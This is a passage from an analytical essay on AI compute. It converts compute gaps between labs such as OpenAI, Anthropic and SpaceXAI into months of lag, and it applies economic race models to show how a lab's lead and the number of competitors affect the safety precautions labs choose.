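ECI points also don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI describes the open-weight lag as four months and as eight ECI points, and compares the eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart. The frontier advances in jumps, so the same number of points can correspond to very different amounts of time.

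A model's score depends on how much compute it uses per question. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. That 23-point difference is far larger than the four points separating the top three labs in November. A lab with more chips can offer the expensive setting to more customers, so extra compute can improve what users get even before the lab trains a new model.

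The measurements are so noisy that a gap of a month or two between the top labs is close to a tie, but they can still distinguish a leading lab from one that is a year behind.

### How to turn a compute ratio into months

The compute lag is the time since the leader had as much compute as a trailing lab has now. Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor of g every year. Over t months it grows by a factor of g^(t/12). If the leader now has R times as much compute as the trailing lab, it was at the trailing lab's level t months ago, where g^(t/12) = R. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

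t = 12 × ln R / ln g

A reasonable value for g is 4. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind's compute grew by a factor of about 3.8 in 2025.

OpenAI had 2.83 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI's compute lag was therefore 12 × ln(2.83) / ln(4) = 12 × 1.04 / 1.39, or about 9.0 months. The table shows what would have happened if one or both labs had received 50% more compute.

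| Who gets 50% more compute | OpenAI | SpaceXAI | Ratio | Compute lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 1.74 million | 0.62 million | 2.8 | 9.0 months |
| SpaceXAI | 1.74 million | 0.92 million | 1.9 | 5.5 months |
| OpenAI | 2.61 million | 0.62 million | 4.3 | 12.5 months |
| Both labs | 2.61 million | 0.92 million | 2.8 | 9.0 months |

A 50% increase in compute gains any lab 3.5 months, because the formula depends only on ratios. A fixed number of chips helps a smaller lab more. An extra 400,000 H100-equivalents would have cut SpaceXAI's lag by 4.3 months, while giving them to OpenAI instead would have lengthened it by only 1.8 months. If both labs had received 400,000, the lag would have fallen to 6.5 months. Whether a new supplier narrows the gap can therefore depend on whether it supplies its customers equally or in proportion to their size.

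Chips lose value quickly when delivery is late. If SpaceXAI's compute quadrupled during 2026, 400,000 H100-equivalents arriving at the end of the year would be worth only 1.3 months, less than a third of their value at the start of the year. A large order for 2028 that seems decisive today may be only a modest addition when it arrives.

By this formula, a lease between rivals can also shift their lags by months. If SpaceXAI's lease of 300,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic had taken effect at the end of 2025, Anthropic's lag behind OpenAI would have fallen from 3.3 months to 1.4, and SpaceXAI's would have risen from 9.0 to 14.8.

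These results are imprecise. SpaceXAI's lag could be anywhere from 5 to 12 months if we combine the low end of Epoch AI's range for one lab with the high end for the other. The lag also depends on the growth rate. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If its compute also only tripled each year, the lag would be 11.4 months instead of 9.0, because a given ratio takes longer to make up when all labs grow more slowly.

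### Does more compute mean better models?

The calculation so far covers only chips. A nine-month lag in compute would put a lab's models nine months behind only if the labs used their chips equally well and for the same purposes.

Anthropic is a good test of the formula, which puts it 3.3 months behind OpenAI at the end of 2025. Yet 11 months later, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on the Intelligence Index. Its faster growth in compute may explain part of this. Anthropic's compute grew by a factor of about 5.7 in 2025, against 4.5 for OpenAI, which reduced its lag from 5.3 months to 3.3. Another year like that would still have left it 1.3 months behind at the end of 2026. The SpaceX lease may have reduced the lag further, but Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025.

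Anthropic also seems to have spent a larger share of its 2025 compute budget on research and training than OpenAI did, a majority compared with about half. If Anthropic's share was 60%, it had about 714,000 H100-equivalents for improving its models, compared with OpenAI's 870,000. It would then have been only 1.7 months behind OpenAI in research compute, and at a share of 73% it would not have been behind.

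SpaceXAI did even better relative to its compute, at least for a while. Its Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August 2026, level with OpenAI's best model and two points behind Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). By then SpaceXAI had rented out one of its largest data centers. But by late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the revised index, and Google came next with 50, eight points behind the leader, so Grok 4.6 must have scored 50 or less if Artificial Analysis included it. The new tests may explain some of the drop, but it also fits the idea that a lab with less compute can reach the front and then struggle to keep up with the next round of releases.

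Meta's compute lag at the end of 2025 was 4.8 months, but its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, reached an ECI score that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached only about two months earlier. Google DeepMind's compute lag was less than a month, but its best available model still looked far behind in September until Argon came out.

So three of the four labs did better than the formula predicts, and one did worse for a time. Among labs with roughly a million H100-equivalents, small differences in compute are weak evidence of which will have the best model. I would trust the formula more when one lab has several times as much compute as another, and when the difference lasts for years.

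### What else closes a gap

Better algorithms can substitute for chips. If a trailing lab gets k times as much out of each chip as the leader does, its effective disadvantage is R divided by k. To cancel OpenAI's advantage at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have needed to get 46% more out of each chip than OpenAI did, and SpaceXAI 183% more. A 46% advantage is plausible. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research on image recognition in which the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. At that rate, a five-month lead in algorithms would have been enough. Language models may improve at a different rate, so this is only a rough estimate.

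Labs used to learn about each other's algorithms from publications. In 2019 OpenAI described in detail how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it revealed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think this knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change jobs, which makes hiring a way to catch up. In 2025 Meta recruited heavily from other labs and spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Meta released Muse Spark less than a year later, but it was also buying a lot of compute, so it's hard to tell how much the new staff contributed.

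A trailing lab can also learn from a rival's finished model through distillation, which means training its own model on the rival model's answers. This costs far less than discovering the same abilities from scratch. American labs accuse Chinese developers of relying on it. The commentator 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence against the strongest version of this charge, because Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic had strengthened its defenses against copying. Moonshot credits its earlier progress to new designs. Neither point rules out that distillation helped. Where weights are public, a lab can start from the published model instead of distilling it.

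Some followers have come close to the leaders with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the computing operations that OpenAI used for GPT-5. With g = 4, the formula gives a lag of 21 months for that ratio, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 1.8 points lower on the ECI. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and one training run is not a lab's whole compute, but those problems alone can't explain such a large mismatch. According to a summary on 4o4-ai.pages.dev, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was surprised that the leading closed models had not pulled further ahead given their advantage in compute.

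If a trailing lab keeps up mainly by copying, more compute may not bring it much closer to the leader, because it still has to wait for the leader's releases. If the leader blocks copying or stops releasing its best models, the trailing lab has to make its own discoveries, and compute for experiments becomes much more important.

### What cheaper compute does for leaders and followers

New suppliers may also make compute cheaper for everyone. Pilz and colleagues analyze this with a simple model. The money a developer invests buys a number of computing operations, which depends on the price and performance of hardware. Those operations produce a model of a certain quality, which depends on the algorithms. An improvement in either step has two effects:

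- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys better performance, so developers who were already ahead can go further.

Suppose compute becomes 20% cheaper. A model that cost $1 billion in compute to train now costs $800 million, which lets in developers who could afford $800 million but not $1 billion (the access effect). Every lab that keeps its budget the same also gets 25% more compute, equal to 1.9 months of growth by the lag formula (the performance effect). The newcomers can build what used to be a leading model, but the leaders can now build a better one, and the lag between them is unchanged.

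The model assumes that every developer gets the same improvement and keeps its spending constant. Pilz and colleagues consider both assumptions unrealistic, and in practice both improvements and spending growth tend to favor the leaders. Large investors have increased their spending faster than everyone else. OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Cheaper chips could even raise total spending at the frontier if labs bought enough extra compute to outweigh the lower prices.

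Companies that design their own chips also get them more cheaply than their customers do. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that an hour on Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less than an hour on a comparable Nvidia chip, including power and other running costs. At that cost, a lab could get about 1.8 times as much compute for the same money, which is worth five months of lead. Google DeepMind can get the full benefit, while Anthropic and other customers get only the part that Google doesn't keep as profit. Google could therefore sell TPUs to other labs and still have a cost advantage over them.

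Followers catch up more easily if better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Once the leaders reach that point, the performance effect does little for them, while the access effect still lets more developers match them. AI may already be near that point for particular jobs, such as sorting customer complaints. Judging by their spending plans, the labs don't expect to reach it soon for AI in general.

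### When a new lab would enter

The number of competitors depends on how close to the leader a lab must be to count. Measured by compute, only Google DeepMind was within three months of OpenAI at the end of 2025, while Anthropic and Meta were also within six months. Measured by model scores in late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were clearly at the front, and Moonshot was about three months behind. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models in 2025.

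Economists usually assume that companies enter a market until the next one would lose money. In an AI race, a lab enters if

p × V > C

where p is its chance of winning, V is the value of the prize and C is the cost of a competitive training program. Suppose the prize is worth $45 billion, all labs that enter are equally likely to win it, and a competitive program costs $10 billion. Of that cost, $6 billion is for compute, a little less than Anthropic's compute bill in 2025, and the rest is for staff, data and so on. The other numbers are invented.

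With four labs in the race, each can expect $11.25 billion, which is more than the $10 billion cost. A fifth lab would reduce everyone's expected prize to $9 billion, so it stays out. If compute becomes 20% cheaper, the compute part of the program falls to $4.8 billion and the total to $8.8 billion. The fifth lab can then expect a small profit, so it enters. A sixth would expect only $7.5 billion and stays out. If compute had become only 10% cheaper, the program would have cost $9.4 billion and the fifth lab would have stayed out too. Moderate price changes can thus leave the number of competitors unchanged until one of them makes entry profitable for the next lab.

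The example assumes that the cost of a competitive program falls with the price of compute. If the four existing labs spend their savings on 25% more compute, the fifth lab must also buy 25% more to be competitive. Its program then costs $10 billion again, so it stays out. In this case, the performance effect cancels the access effect, and cheaper chips lead to better models without adding a competitor.

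Rising budgets raise the cost of entry much faster than a plausible price cut lowers it. If the cost of keeping up triples every year, as OpenAI's planned compute spending does, a one-time 20% price cut offsets less than two and a half months of that increase. Newcomers could enter only if prices kept falling quickly or the leaders stopped expanding.

Newcomers are also unlikely to have an equal chance of winning. If entry costs $8.8 billion and the prize is $45 billion, a lab needs at least a 19.6% chance of winning to justify entering. A startup with no customers that is a year behind would probably fall below that threshold, even if it could borrow the money. An established company with researchers, data and revenue from another business has better odds, so the next serious competitor is more likely to be a company like Meta than a startup.

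The entry condition also applies to labs already in the race. If a lab owns its chips, its cost of competing includes the rent it could earn by leasing them out, which helps explain SpaceXAI's lease to Anthropic. More chips from other suppliers could lower rents and make leasing less attractive. Some trailing labs might then use their existing chips for their own models again, which would make the race more crowded even without new entrants.

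## Work out what a narrower gap does to safety

When extra chips bring a trailing lab closer to the leader, how much safety the leader gives up depends on what the trailing lab would do if the leader slowed down. *Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sets out a simple model of this, and several later race models extend it.

### The model

In this model, several labs compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each lab has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the lab with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

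A lab's score is its capability c minus its level of precautions s, so one unit of capability equals the progress a lab gives up by going from no precautions to full ones. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible lab can beat a fully cautious strongest lab by dropping all precautions, whereas if μ is 5, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

A lab gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the lab gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the lab doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. A lab can have a high e without being hostile to its rivals, for example if it expects to lose all its customers to the winner.

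### How the leader's safety depends on its lead

Suppose every lab knows every other lab's capability. The leader is ahead of the second lab by Δ and chooses safety level s. To get a higher score, the second lab must choose a safety level below s − Δ. It can do one of two things:

- If it overtakes, it wins with a safety level just under s − Δ, so its payoff is about s − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e) × s.

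Overtaking does not pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s

Subtracting s from both sides and changing the signs gives Δ ≥ e × s, so the leader can deter the second lab with any safety level up to

s = Δ / e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses exactly this level, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. This matches the result in *Racing to the precipice*. The formula excludes other equilibria with less safety, in which the second lab picks a safety level so low that it would regret winning with it.

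If e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. The second lab would get just under 0.2 by overtaking and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by holding back, so it holds back. If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. A lead of 0.5 or more allows full safety, so shrinking a lead from 0.9 to 0.6 does no harm in this model.

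The formula uses the second lab's e because that is the lab the leader has to deter, so cross-ownership can affect the risk. As a part-owner of Anthropic, Google loses less than another rival would if Anthropic wins. If that lowered Google's e from 0.5 to 0.4, a lead of 0.1 for Anthropic would mean a 75% risk instead of 80%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gets a similar effect by having labs promise to donate part of any enormous profits, which makes losing less bad compared with winning.

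The straight-line relation between lead and safety comes from the model's simple set-up. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, models the same kind of race in an economy that AI makes richer. A longer lead also improves the outcome there, but along an S-curve. The first bit of extra lead barely helps, the next helps a lot, and past a certain point more lead adds nothing.

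### Why more labs usually mean a smaller lead

If the capabilities of n labs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, they divide that range into n + 1 pieces, each with an average length of μ / (n + 1). The leader's lead over the second lab is one of these pieces, so it shrinks on average as the number of labs grows. The table uses μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| Number of labs | Average lead | Average disaster risk |
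|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 67% |

In this model, the number of labs does not by itself affect risk. A third lab raises the risk only because it might end up near the top, and if it ends up third, it changes nothing. New chip suppliers could therefore bring in several minor competitors without affecting the leader's precautions. In later models, the number of firms does matter by itself. For example, in the model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each added firm makes the others shift resources from safety to speed.

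### What labs know about each other

Labs don't know each other's capabilities exactly, and *Racing to the precipice* also solves the cases where they know less. The table applies its formulas to two labs.

| What the labs know | Risk if e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 | Risk if e = 1 and μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 78% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

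Risk is lowest in both columns when no lab knows any lab's capability, but the order of the other two cases reverses. If each lab knows only its own capability, weak labs cut corners on safety, so the winner is dangerous only if all the labs are weak. If capabilities are public, the danger arises when the top two labs are close in capability. As μ grows, this becomes more likely than all the labs being weak.

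Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, describe two opposite effects of learning a rival's capability. Labs compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as one illustration. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built up fast, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. If the real numbers had been public, it might have felt less need to hurry. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, made the United States hurry more by showing that the Soviet program was at least level. The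 Americans gave their own delayed project priority and launched a satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the mechanism, so they are weak evidence that it is common.

AI labs are between the private and public cases because they can test each other's released models but not the unreleased ones. Large chip contracts add to what is public, since anyone who reads Anthropic's prospectus can estimate how much compute it will have in 2028. That estimate could calm rivals or alarm them, depending on whether it puts Anthropic far ahead of them or level with them.

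### How much a small lead decides

In the original model, the lab with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their version, a lead of d multiplies a lab's odds of winning by exp(m × d), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of winning if m = 10 and 62% if m = 5. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the formula Δ / e.

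With two equal labs, the calculation is short. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a lab's chance of winning by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s, so the gain is mεes/4. The cost is ε/2, because the lab wins half the time and is then less safe by ε. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = 2 / (m × e)

With e = 0.5, equal labs choose a safety level of 0.4 if m = 10 and 0.8 if m = 5. Solving the same conditions for unequal labs gives the rest of this table, which shows the risk of disaster.

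| Lead | Highest score always wins | m = 10 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 51% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 58% | 19% |
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 20% |

Halving the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 20 percentage points of risk in the original model, 7 if m = 10 and 4 if m = 5. Decisiveness matters far more in this table than the size of the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. For races in which capabilities are public, though, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck.

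Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds an effect in the same direction using a different model, in which three labs choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The risk of catastrophe is 75% in the baseline, 49% if the contest is half as decisive, and 81% if it is twice as decisive. These are scenario figures, and the baseline risk comes from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

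Gan's measure of decisiveness is useful because it is in months. In his baseline, a head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. An extra 400,000 H100-equivalents would have cut SpaceXAI's lag behind OpenAI from 9.0 months to 4.7. If a month of compute were worth a month of progress, that would have raised SpaceXAI's chance of winning a two-lab race from 34% to 41%, a real change that would still have left OpenAI the favorite.

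Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Anthropic's rise suggests that a lead in chips isn't very decisive. A lead in automated AI research could be much more decisive if the first lab to have it kept pulling away.

### When the lab behind is the dangerous one

In *Racing to the precipice*, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The second lab loses, so its low safety level does no damage. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's precautions also affect the overall risk. The risk then rises, partly because losers tend to be the labs that take fewer precautions, and partly because each lab bears less of the harm from its own carelessness.

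In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a case in which a larger gap is worse. Two states gain technical knowledge over time, and each can use the technology now or wait to understand it better. A state that uses the most powerful version it can build runs a high risk of disaster. A state with more knowledge can use an equally powerful version at a lower risk. In one example, these risks are 11% and 1% per attempt.

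A simplified version shows when the lab behind would gamble. Assume that the leader will certainly win if the laggard waits, and that the laggard has one attempt. Compared with losing, a win gains it e, and a disaster costs it 1 − e. It gambles if

w × e > d × (1 − e)

where w is its chance of winning and d its chance of causing a disaster. With d = 11% and e = 0.5, it needs a better than 11% chance of winning. With e = 0.8, less than 3% is enough.

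A laggard with almost no chance of winning therefore waits, while one with a moderate chance may gamble if it hates losing enough. If it then catches up, it can compete just as effectively at a risk of 1% instead of 11%, so the total risk falls. Stafford and colleagues conclude that a gap is riskier than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win, but that a tie is riskier when either is lower, because the laggard holds back. With three competitors and moderate values, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard.

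*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that can only pause or race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they race. Near parity, both states race unless they consider a catastrophe very harmful. With a wider gap, there are levels of harm at which the leader pauses, because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it. A wide gap may therefore make only the leader careful.

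Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often. When both players had just moved safely, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter.

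That result is fragile because it was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis, and the researchers had not planned to test it. It also disappeared after a player's own unsafe move. The opponent's last move had a stronger influence. If that move was unsafe, it raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%. This suggests a reckless trailing lab could make a leader less careful even if the gap between them stayed the same.

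### Four assumptions that may not hold

The original model has one winner. RAND describes national competition over AI as five related races, including separate ones for military power and for adoption across the economy. If labs can likewise lead in different markets, a lab loses less by coming second. That lowers e, so a narrower gap does less damage to safety.

The model also assumes a single moment of victory. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms instead earn profits continuously and can change speed at any time. Both are in danger whenever the leader's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If the danger is great enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader slows down or pauses until the other firm catches up, and both then advance only as fast as the threshold rises. The gap closes, and the race becomes safer. If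 the danger is low, both firms race, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. The earlier model's finish line fits even worse with the view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades.

The third assumption is that capability is fixed. Labs in the model can respond to a smaller lead only by cutting safety, whereas a real leader can also rent more compute. In Currie's second model, the leader can deter its rival by investing in either capability or safety. A leader can also wait before responding. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a lead gives a lab time to respond, because a follower must first catch up. A lab with large chip deliveries due in six months might let its lead narrow briefly without dropping any precautions.

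Finally, the model assumes that each unit of safety always reduces progress by one unit. Suppose instead that it reduces progress by only k units, because some of the work also improves the product. The second lab then has to give up Δ/k of safety to overtake, and the leader's safety level becomes Δ / (k × e). If k is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Safety methods that slow progress less can therefore make up for a narrower gap, and halving k has the same effect as doubling the lead.

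### Extra chips for a trailing lab and for a leading lab

To apply the model to chips, we need to know how many months full precautions would delay the leader. Suppose the delay is 12 months and e is 0.5. The leader can then take full precautions if it is at least six months ahead. Both numbers are invented, and e may be harder to estimate because it depends on how a rival feels about losing.

The table uses the earlier example of a leading lab with 1.6 million H100-equivalents and a trailing lab with 1 million. It converts the gap in compute into months with the lag formula and treats those months as the lead in capability, which if anything overstates the effect of chips. The last column allows for luck.

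| Supply case | Lead | Risk if the highest score always wins | Risk if m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.1 months | 32% | 7% |
| Equal price cut | 4.1 months | 32% | 7% |
| 400,000 extra for the trailing lab | 1.2 months | 81% | 19% |
| 400,000 extra for the leading lab | 6.0 months | 0% | 5% |

Giving extra chips to the trailing lab raises the risk in both columns, and by more than giving the same chips to the leader would lower it. The leader can't do better than full safety, so chips that extend its lead beyond six months don't reduce the risk any further in the first column. The direction of these effects is more robust than the percentages, which mean little, but it depends on three conditions.

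One assumption is that the trailing lab stays behind. If it received 1.2 million extra H100-equivalents instead of 400,000, it would overtake and lead by 2.8 months, and the risk in the first column would be 54%. The risk is greatest when the delivery makes the two labs equal, so a larger delivery can be safer than a medium one.

The trailing lab must also be the leader's closest rival. Giving Anthropic 400,000 extra H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have moved it just past Google DeepMind into second place by compute, but OpenAI's lead would have stayed at 0.8 months. The top labs are already so close that most chip deliveries to other labs can't bring them much closer.

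The last condition is that the trailing lab wasn't already gambling. If enmity is high and the lab is behind but capable, Stafford and colleagues' result suggests that helping it catch up would make the race safer. I doubt that chips alone would have this effect, because in their model a laggard becomes safer by understanding the technology better, and a lab could use new TPUs to train a larger model that it understands no better than the last one. Extra chips could also give a lab that had no hope of winning just enough of a chance that it starts to gamble.

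Extra chips for the leader have a similar complication. They may discourage the trailing lab from competing, or leave it far enough behind to be desperate but not far enough to give up. The benefit in the table also depends on the leader wanting to be careful. In the model, every lab considers a disaster the worst possible outcome and knows how likely its own choices are to cause one. A leader that underestimates the danger would have less reason to spend its six months on precautions, and might use the extra chips to go faster.

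## Work out what more competitors do to safety

In *Racing to the precipice*, a third or fourth lab affects safety only if it ends up near the front. In two models from 2026, the number of labs has its own effect on safety. These two models differ in where a new lab's compute comes from, which depends on how chips are supplied.

Suppose three labs have 1.6 million H100-equivalents each, or 4.8 million in total. If a fourth lab gets its chips from the other three, all four end up with 1.2 million and the total stays the same. If a new supplier gives the fourth lab 1.6 million of its own, the others keep what they have and the total rises to 6.4 million.

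### Dividing a fixed stock of compute

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build AGI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt every firm, including those that lost the race. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms together put more of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

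A simplified version shows why this happens. The formulas and numbers are an illustration, not theirs. In this version, n labs have equal compute, and each puts a share x of it into speed and the rest into safety. A lab's chance of arriving first is proportional to the compute it puts into speed, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability x. A lab gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if a rival wins safely, and −D if there is a disaster.

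If all labs choose the same x, one of them might consider moving a small extra share ε from safety to speed. This has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε(n − 1)/(n²x). Winning instead of a rival is worth 1 − x, the chance that the outcome is safe.
- It wins with probability 1/n, and its AI is then more likely to cause a disaster by ε. A disaster instead of a safe win costs it 1 + D.

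In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

(n − 1)(1 − x) / (n²x) = (1 + D) / n

Solving for x gives

x = (n − 1) / (n(2 + D) − 1)

The table uses D = 1, which makes a disaster as bad for a lab as a safe win is good. It sets compute so that three labs putting everything into speed would reach AGI in a year on average.

| Number of labs | Disaster risk | Average wait if labs divide a fixed stock | Average wait if each lab has its own stock |
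|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 4 | 27% | 3.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 5 | 29% | 3.5 years | 2.1 years |

Risk rises with the number of labs because a lab that speeds up takes its extra chance of winning from its rivals. With more labs, rivals hold more of the total chance of winning, so a lab can gain more by speeding up. The effect weakens quickly, and going from four labs to five adds less than a third as much risk as going from two to three.

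In this version, a new lab has the same effect on risk whether or not it brings its own compute. But a fourth lab with its own chips brings AGI forward by more than a year, compared with about four months if it takes chips from the others. The lost time matters if governments or outside researchers need it to prepare.

### The critical number of competitors

This calculation assumes that labs don't mind waiting. If they do, the amount of compute each lab has also affects risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that whether more compute raises or lowers risk depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. The expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive for labs when the market is below that size, and when it is above, they race even though the expected payoff is negative.

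More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster reverses above the critical number of firms. Extra resources may improve safety when there are fewer firms, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. It follows that they make AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number.

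The simplified version produces the same pattern if labs discount future payoffs at a rate r. Let R be each lab's compute, measured by how many times a year it would reach AGI on average if it put everything into speed. Lab i's payoff is then

R × (xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − D × Σxⱼ²) / (r + R × Σxⱼ)

where Σ means adding up over all labs. The top of the fraction is the rate at which the lab can expect safe wins, minus D times the rate at which anyone causes a disaster. The bottom accounts for the wait.

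When somebody reaches AGI, each lab has a 1/n chance of being the winner, so the event is worth (1 − x)/n − Dx to each lab. In equilibrium, this value is zero when n = 2 + 1/D, however much compute the labs have. With D = 1, the critical number of labs is three. The next table uses a discount rate of 10% a year. A lab that put everything into speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI in the "little compute" column, and one year in the last column.

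| Number of labs | Value to each lab when AGI arrives (ample compute) | Disaster risk with little compute | Disaster risk with ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | −0.09 | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| 5 | −0.14 | 26.7% | 28.2% |

With two labs, both want AGI to arrive, and both lose by waiting. More compute shortens the wait, so they can put a larger share of it into safety. With four labs, each would rather AGI came later, which gives it a reason to hold back. But if all of them have a lot of compute, AGI will arrive soon whatever any one lab does. Holding back then delays AGI only a little, so each lab puts a larger share of its compute into speed.

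Four labs would race even though racing is worth −0.09 to each of them, because dropping out alone would be worse. A lab that dropped out while the others carried on would still face their 27% risk of disaster but have no chance of winning, which is worth −0.27. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, gives this explanation for the original model, and the school suggests it may be why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions to build it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of investment timing, which has a "suicide region" where firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting to lose money. That result also assumes a large prize for the winner and little for anyone else.

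Because of this cutoff, the same cut in chip prices could make a race between two labs safer and a race between five more dangerous. It is hard to know which side of the cutoff the real race is on, because nobody has measured D, which is how bad the labs think a disaster would be for them. In the simplified version, the cutoff is six labs if D = 0.25 and less than three if D = 2.

Dziuda's preferred policy is to limit the number of competitors and then support them, so that they have room for both safety and progress. A new chip supplier may support competitors without limiting their number. It gives the existing labs more compute, but it may also bring in a competitor that takes the industry past the cutoff.

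### Giving each new lab compute of its own

In Gan's model, each lab keeps its own compute when another enters. The race covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab puts a share x of its compute into capability research and a fixed 5% into safety research, and serves customers with the rest. A lab that goes slower is usually safer in this model because it reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge.

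A lab's payoff is

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The symbols mean:

- H is the industry's cumulative hazard, and e^(−H) is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's payoff.
- T is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%.
- Π is the commercial prize, and p is the lab's chance of winning it.
- B is what the lab is worth without the prize. Gan sets Π to three times B.

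Gan assumes that each of N labs contributes one Nth of the hazard, so if they all do the same amount of research, the total hazard is the same for two labs as for five. Gan does this to separate the effect of competition on the labs' choices from the danger of simply having more labs.

To find the equilibrium, suppose a lab considers taking one month longer. It loses r because its payoff comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its chance of winning the prize falls. Here κ is the decisiveness of the contest, fitted at 7.5% a month, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB).

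In return, the lab lowers the hazard. Let V be the amount by which H would fall if every lab took a month longer. One lab acting alone gets one Nth of that, so the delay is worthwhile if

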